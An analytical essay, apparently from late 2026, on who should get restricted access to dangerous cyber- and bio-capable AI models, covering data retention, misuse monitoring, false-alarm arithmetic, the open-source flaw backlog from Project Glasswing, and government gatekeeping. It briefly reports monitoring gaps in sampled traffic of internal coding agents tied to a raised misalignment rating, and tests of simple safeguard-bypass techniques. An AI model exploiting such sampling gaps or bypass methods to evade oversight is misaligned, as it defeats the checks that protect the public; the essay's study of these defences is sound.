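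Cloud companies enforce data-retention requirements in software. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's Bedrock service blocks requests to a model that requires retention if the customer's account is set to keep no data. This is more dependable than a contract term because a customer cannot break the requirement by mistake.

Thirty days of records are enough to detect many patterns but not to investigate every intrusion. If the Russian hackers who spent seven weeks inside Microsoft had used a restricted model throughout, the records of the first 19 days would have been deleted by the time anyone looked, except for conversations the system had already flagged. The early records of a biological project lasting several months would be lost in the same way. Keeping exempt users' records for a year would help investigators, but it would also give attackers more secrets to steal.

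Stored data also helps only if people or automated systems examine enough of it. When monitoring its internal traffic, Anthropic sampled some types heavily and others hardly at all. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. If there were 100 harmful requests, a random sample at that rate would have an 82% chance of missing them all. A 25% sample, which Anthropic used for some riskier actions by coding agents, would almost certainly include at least one. By the end of August, the company had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

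In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it will not keep their requests or the answers, even on its most capable models. It concedes that its existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately, and that some serious risks become visible only across several. OpenAI is stricter with Daybreak users, who have the most dangerous access and do not get zero retention by default. Under its Fairwind terms, Google leaves much of the monitoring to partners.

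### Confidentiality and oversight

Partners have good reasons to object when a developer stores their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what the company heard from more than 100 of them. Banks, law firms and drug companies hold material that only certain people may legally see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. A Glasswing partner's conversations may also describe unfixed security flaws, and a developer that stored such conversations from 200 partners would become a very attractive target for attackers.

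The developer's case for monitoring is that a partner may not know it has been compromised. A thief who steals one employee's login at each of five companies might ask a few harmless-looking questions from each account. None of the five would see much, but a developer that could compare the accounts might recognise that the questions belong to one project. Anthropic has seen attempted misuse with stolen business credentials, and argues that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The developer also has a responsibility to people outside the contract, who would suffer from an attack but have no say in the partner's privacy terms.

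Both companies have proposed compromises. Anthropic planned to introduce its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from autumn 2026. These let customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of weapons work, cyberattacks and stolen credentials. They send any warnings directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the traffic.

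OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, would also look for patterns across related interactions while keeping the content from OpenAI's staff, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. The difference is that OpenAI itself would receive the warning, as a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

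Anthropic's design may well be the better one when a login is stolen, because a bank's security team can phone the employee and ask about last night's requests, which no reviewer at Anthropic could do. It is much worse when the partner's network is breached, because an intruder who controls the partner's cloud account might be able to delete the records or intercept the warnings. If the partner itself is dishonest, the warnings go to the organisation under suspicion.

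A developer could preserve most of the privacy and still cover those cases. It would keep its own count of serious warnings, without the conversations behind them, and suspend access if a partner left a warning unanswered for a day. For users with exemptions, it should also have the right to read the flagged conversations. A company that wants a model without its usual safeguards can reasonably accept more scrutiny in return.

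Commercial pressure works against such conditions. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic was backing away from its 30-day rule after complaints from businesses, two weeks after OpenAI's promise. The change is narrower than that headline suggests, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models designated in November, offers eligible customers a temporary exception for the public Fable models only and keeps the restricted Mythos models under the rule. Anthropic can withdraw the exception if it finds misuse, but the exception also leaves it with less data for detecting misuse.

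### Why most alarms about vetted users are false

Suppose a programme has 10,000 approved users, one of whom is a threat actor, and a monitor that flags 90% of threat actors and 1% of honest users each month. The monitor will raise about 100 false alarms a month, and about 1 alarm in 112 will be real.

A 1% false alarm rate is optimistic for vetted users, because their ordinary work resembles misuse. Penetration testers write attack code and virologists ask how viruses spread. In Anthropic's tests, an experimental classifier wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of advanced biology questions, and 21.5% after the company retrained it to resist new jailbreaks. Anthropic thought adding harmless training examples could reduce the problem, so current classifiers may do better. But exempt biologists ask such questions every day, so even a much better monitor could flag a large share of them at least once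 a month.

| Honest users flagged in a month | False alarms | Chance of flagging the threat actor | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90% | 1 in 112 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 90% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 20%, then a second filter | 11 | 45% | 1 in 25 |

Anthropic's staff read 50 cases a week for internal use. At that rate, reviewers would need 40 weeks to get through 2,000 alarms, so the exposure window could last months even if the monitor flagged the right person on the first day. Anthropic may have partly meant this by "actionable" in February.

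The last row shows the effect of a stricter second check. According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cuts false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives. The table assumes it discards only half of them. Reviewers could then read every alarm in a morning or two, but the threat actor would go unnoticed that month more often than not.

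Stolen accounts are easier to detect than malicious owners. A login from a new device, activity at four in the morning or a sudden tenfold rise in requests is suspicious whatever the questions are about, and the real owner can quickly confirm whether the activity was theirs. A malicious virologist may use their usual laptop, keep normal hours and ask the same questions as an honest one. To detect a malicious owner, the developer has to compare the requests with the project it approved, which requires a specific description of that project.

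### What is known about detecting insiders

Espionage cases give little reason to expect quick detection. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, for example, went uncaught for 30 years. Collecting more data does not always help. In Bruce Ivins's case, the warning signs were already on file, but nobody acted on them.

None of this gives a detection rate, because nobody can count the insiders who were never found. Delaney and colleagues recommend logging, anomaly detection, rate limits and multi-party authorisation against insiders, but give no measured figures for how often these work. They ask developers to report how much known bad behaviour their monitors catch and how many false alarms those monitors raise, but only for monitors that watch AI models. Regulators should ask for the same two figures for monitors that watch people.

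Anthropic learned about both the contractors' key and the deleted jobs from people rather than from monitoring. Partners' employees, vendors' contractors and outsiders therefore need an easy way to report misuse, including misuse by their own managers.

A developer can also measure detection directly by having testers misuse approved accounts. Early in 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar test on partner accounts could record how many hours pass before anyone responds. Repeating the test every few months without warning would let the developer estimate its exposure window before a real intrusion.

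## How many users should be admitted, and who should decide?

A developer should admit another user or organisation as long as the added benefit exceeds the added expected harm. Better security lowers the expected harm from each new member, so a well-protected programme can admit more of them. The developer has to make this comparison for each addition, because a programme's total benefits can exceed its total harms long after new members have begun to add more harm than benefit.

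### A small example

The middle estimates were a 0.6% chance per year that a partner organisation is compromised and a 10% chance that the intruder then does serious harm. If serious harm costs $500 million on average, each partner adds $300,000 of expected harm a year. The $500 million figure and the benefits below are invented. In this example, the developer admits the most important defenders first.

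| Organisations, in order of admission | Yearly benefit from each | Yearly expected harm from each | Net gain from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | $10 million | $300,000 | $485 million |
| Next 150 | $2 million | $300,000 | $255 million |
| Next 800 | $400,000 | $300,000 | $80 million |
| Next 9,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | −$1,800 million |

The developer should stop at 1,000 organisations, for a net gain of $820 million. Admitting 5,000 would still produce a net gain of $20 million, but the additional 4,000 organisations would reduce the gain by $800 million.

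In this example, each additional organisation adds less benefit because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, including organisations without access to the model. The added benefit could also rise as more organisations are admitted, because small organisations are often the least protected. A rural water company with one IT specialist may gain more from an AI model than a global bank that employs hundreds. If each of the last 9,000 organisations gained $400,000 instead of $100,000, the developer should admit all of them.

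Better security can have the same effect. If the developer halved both the chance of compromise and the chance that an intruder does serious harm, expected harm would fall to $75,000 per partner, and all 10,000 would be worth admitting.

The rule applies to individuals too. A bank's tenth analyst may find flaws that the first nine missed, but its thousandth probably won't, and every analyst given access is another possible insider.

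### What restricted access has achieved

Project Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May. Several partners said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it, and the update gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed. Mozilla's results are encouraging. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

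There is more evidence on a separate project, in which Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source programs. Their code is public, and volunteers often maintain it. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it found, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The latest count below comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

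| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 530 serious ones | 75 of the 530 |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |
| 2 November | 37,966 | about 5,100 | 217 in the ledger |
| 30 November | not stated | about 5,100 | 629 |

By 2 November, outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 findings and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Because nobody had yet checked most of the findings, VulnCheck is too harsh in calling 217 fixes out of 37,966 a "staggering failure". The ledger also seems to lag behind Anthropic's other counts.

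The share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed is a fairer measure. It was about one in eight at the end of November, compared with one in seven in May, though the May count covered only serious flaws. Maintainers are fixing many more flaws than in May, but the backlog has grown much faster.

Some of that backlog is not worth fixing. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, he had analysed 34 of them by early November, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor.

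Human reviewers are the main bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Anthropic now lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but gives more work to maintainers who were already overloaded, some of whom had asked the company to slow down.

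Organisations that own their code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic reported that, in three weeks this spring, business customers used a public Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. This suggests giving priority to organisations that can fix what they find. Since these customers used a public model, the benefit of restricted access is only what the restricted model adds.

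Leaving flaws unfixed for longer has become more dangerous because other models increasingly find the same ones. For this reason, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. Anthropic also acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported were past the 90-day deadline but still unpublished.

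VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. We can't infer much from this about the value of restriction. The number would be low if the company had exaggerated the danger, as Garrity believes, but also if giving defenders a head start had worked.

### Four views on how widely to share

Some people want to admit very few users. Anthropic began this way in April, and the US government was stricter in June, when it approved only about 20 customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A few well-chosen partners can provide much of the benefit with little of the risk. In the example above, the first 50 organisations account for 59% of the largest possible net gain. The best reply is that a software update from Microsoft cannot fix a hospital's badly configured network. Somebody has to examine that particular network, and a very small programme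 leaves the hospital without the best tool for the job.

Others would admit many verified defenders, as OpenAI and Google have done. Anthropic moved further in this direction on 6 October, when it made Glasswing part of a larger Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Security teams can now apply for the level that suits their work. The case for broader access is persuasive because attackers can choose the weakest target, which is rarely among the first 50 partners.

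The backlog is a good argument against admitting thousands more people to search other people's code, since the same volunteers would have to handle their reports, but a much weaker one against admitting organisations that would repair their own systems.

If developers released models to everyone with safeguards, they would not have to choose which defenders get access. This is Anthropic's long-term goal, and Google has already released public versions of its latest models. There is some evidence that safeguards can work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested simple ways of getting past a model's safeguards. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, but never on the protected Claude models. However, the researchers work for Anthropic, and simple techniques are not the hardest test. The main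 objection to general release is that strict filters also block many defenders, who then need vetted access anyway. Anthropic's pause on new public releases also suggests that its filters are not yet good enough for its next models.

The remaining view is that restriction cannot help for long. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have advanced so far that the debate no longer matters. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

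The release of GLM-5.3 soon supported Uren's argument. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the developer, Z.ai, gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model and then published its weights. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had forecast in June that such models would arrive in 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 took less than three.

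Supporters of restriction can reply that a few months are worth having, and that each new restricted model gives defenders another head start. The value of a head start depends on how defenders use it. By early September, soon after GLM-5.3 became freely available, maintainers had fixed only a few hundred of the open-source flaws Anthropic had found. Glasswing's partners may have done far better with their own code.

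The feared wave of attacks had not appeared by early October either. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. If such models are less dangerous than Anthropic thinks, restricting them also achieves less. But a month is a short time, and victims often don't know which tools an attacker used.

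A downloadable rival can also change how many partners should be admitted. Suppose four in five intruders could do the same damage with GLM-5.3. Each partner in the example would then add only $60,000 of expected harm, and all 10,000 would be worth admitting. But if defenders could also get four fifths of their benefit from GLM-5.3, the right number would still be 1,000. The answer therefore depends on which side is more willing to use the open model. Criminals won't mind its weak safeguards, but a power company's lawyers might object to a Chinese model. This difference is a good reason to widen access to a restricted model once an open equivalent exists.

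### Why biology may call for fewer users

A software patch can reach millions of computers within weeks and stop an attack from working on them. A vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop, test and distribute, so a few months' head start helps defenders less against a virus than against a cyberattack.

The number of useful defenders also differs between cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need advanced cyber capabilities, because nearly every organisation has computers to protect. Far fewer laboratories need unrestricted help with dangerous pathogens, so the benefit of admitting more users probably falls after fewer have been admitted.

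The worst outcomes are also more extreme. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers help with novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. It has no similar threshold for cyberattacks. thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the main threats in its August risk report, but understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

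Together, these differences support giving many vetted users access to most cyber capabilities, under fairly temporary restrictions, and giving only a small group access to the most dangerous biological capabilities, under lasting restrictions. Both fields have exceptions. A tool that could shut down a country's power grid should be restricted more like those biological capabilities, while a vaccine team working during an epidemic might save enough lives to justify an exemption that would normally be too risky.

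### Who decides now

Developers choose most users, but the US government showed in June 2026 that it can overrule them. An executive order set up a voluntary framework for government experts to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, a Commerce Department directive barred foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even by Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to comply, according to Louise Marie Hurel's RUSI commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

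Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It kept Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, offline for a few more days. On the same day, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

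Those limits were temporary, but the framework has outlasted them. Lawfare's October analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. As of December 2026, developers run the access programmes, but the government has shown that it can stop a release or limit who gets it, under rules that outsiders cannot read.

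### Objections to how they decide

US Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained in June that officials were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Hurel contrasts the order's classified threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly sets out when regulators may demand access to a model. Some secrecy about threats is reasonable, but applicants could still receive the general criteria and a reason for refusal.

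Developers are open to a similar complaint. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to the two companies' models as a new source of competitive advantage in the security industry. Glasswing's launch partners included the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the cloud business of Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic. There were good reasons to choose all three, since they protect or run systems that many others depend on, but a rival that Anthropic left out would still have reason to ask for an independent decision.

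Foreign allies worry instead about losing access to American models. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had reportedly received access to Mythos Preview by 2 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later, the US order showed that allies could lose such access overnight. Hurel warns that such decisions encourage other countries to build their own models or use Chinese open-weight ones. Excluding an ally's hospitals could therefore push them towards a model whose use no American developer can monitor.

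Restricting outside users also does not limit how a developer uses its own models. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". Anthropic's August risk report described a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company planned to use only internally. No outside partner could leak access to it, but the public would know very little about how Anthropic's staff used it.

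### The case for state involvement

A developer earns money from each user it admits but would pay only part of the cost of a national blackout, so it may admit too many. It may also admit too few, because it would be blamed for a disaster but gets little reward when a user it admits keeps a small town's water supply safe. A government can take these wider harms and benefits into account. It may also know that an applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service, which a developer could not learn from an online application form.

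Governments can misjudge the risk too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable 5 offline. Political appointees may also favour friendly companies. Hurel adds that developers want government contracts, which gives them a reason to accept demands they would otherwise resist.

A better arrangement would divide the work. Legislators would set the criteria in public, and government agencies would check applicants for threats that only they can see. Developers would monitor use, because they can see the requests. An independent body would hear appeals and set time limits on emergency bans. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run large projects like Glasswing. Hurel wants shared, published criteria for trusted status. Publishing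 the criteria would help an impostor a little, but developers already say publicly that they check identity, need and security.

### Anthropic's proposed standard for the industry

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, sets a standard for insiders that is much stricter than any developer is known to meet. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" to cause a catastrophe. The argument must cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and the possibility that someone secretly alters a model.

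Anthropic expects this to require rules for internal use, strict separation of duties, and monitoring that even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers could not get around. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard was meant to cover. Previously, the standard had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

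The new standard also says that no user or team, even one backed by a powerful state, should become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the product or stealing its weights. Taken literally, that includes vetted partners. This would limit the admission rule, because a developer could not justify a significant rise in catastrophic risk by pointing to thousands of patched flaws. Below that limit, the developer could still weigh ordinary harms against benefits.

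However, this is only a recommendation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone, because less careful competitors might then take the lead. It does promise to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead and a model that can automate AI research. thezvi doubts that such thresholds constrain companies much, and expects a developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

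A more serious weakness is that the insider requirement applies only at the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic said in August it had not reached. The policy's recommendations for chemical and biological weapons concentrate on customers and on people who steal models or gain unauthorised access to them, and do not explicitly cover an authorised employee who uses an unguarded internal version. Such an employee could be dangerous well before AI can replace a research team, so the insider requirement should apply as soon as a model can give significant help with a biological weapon.
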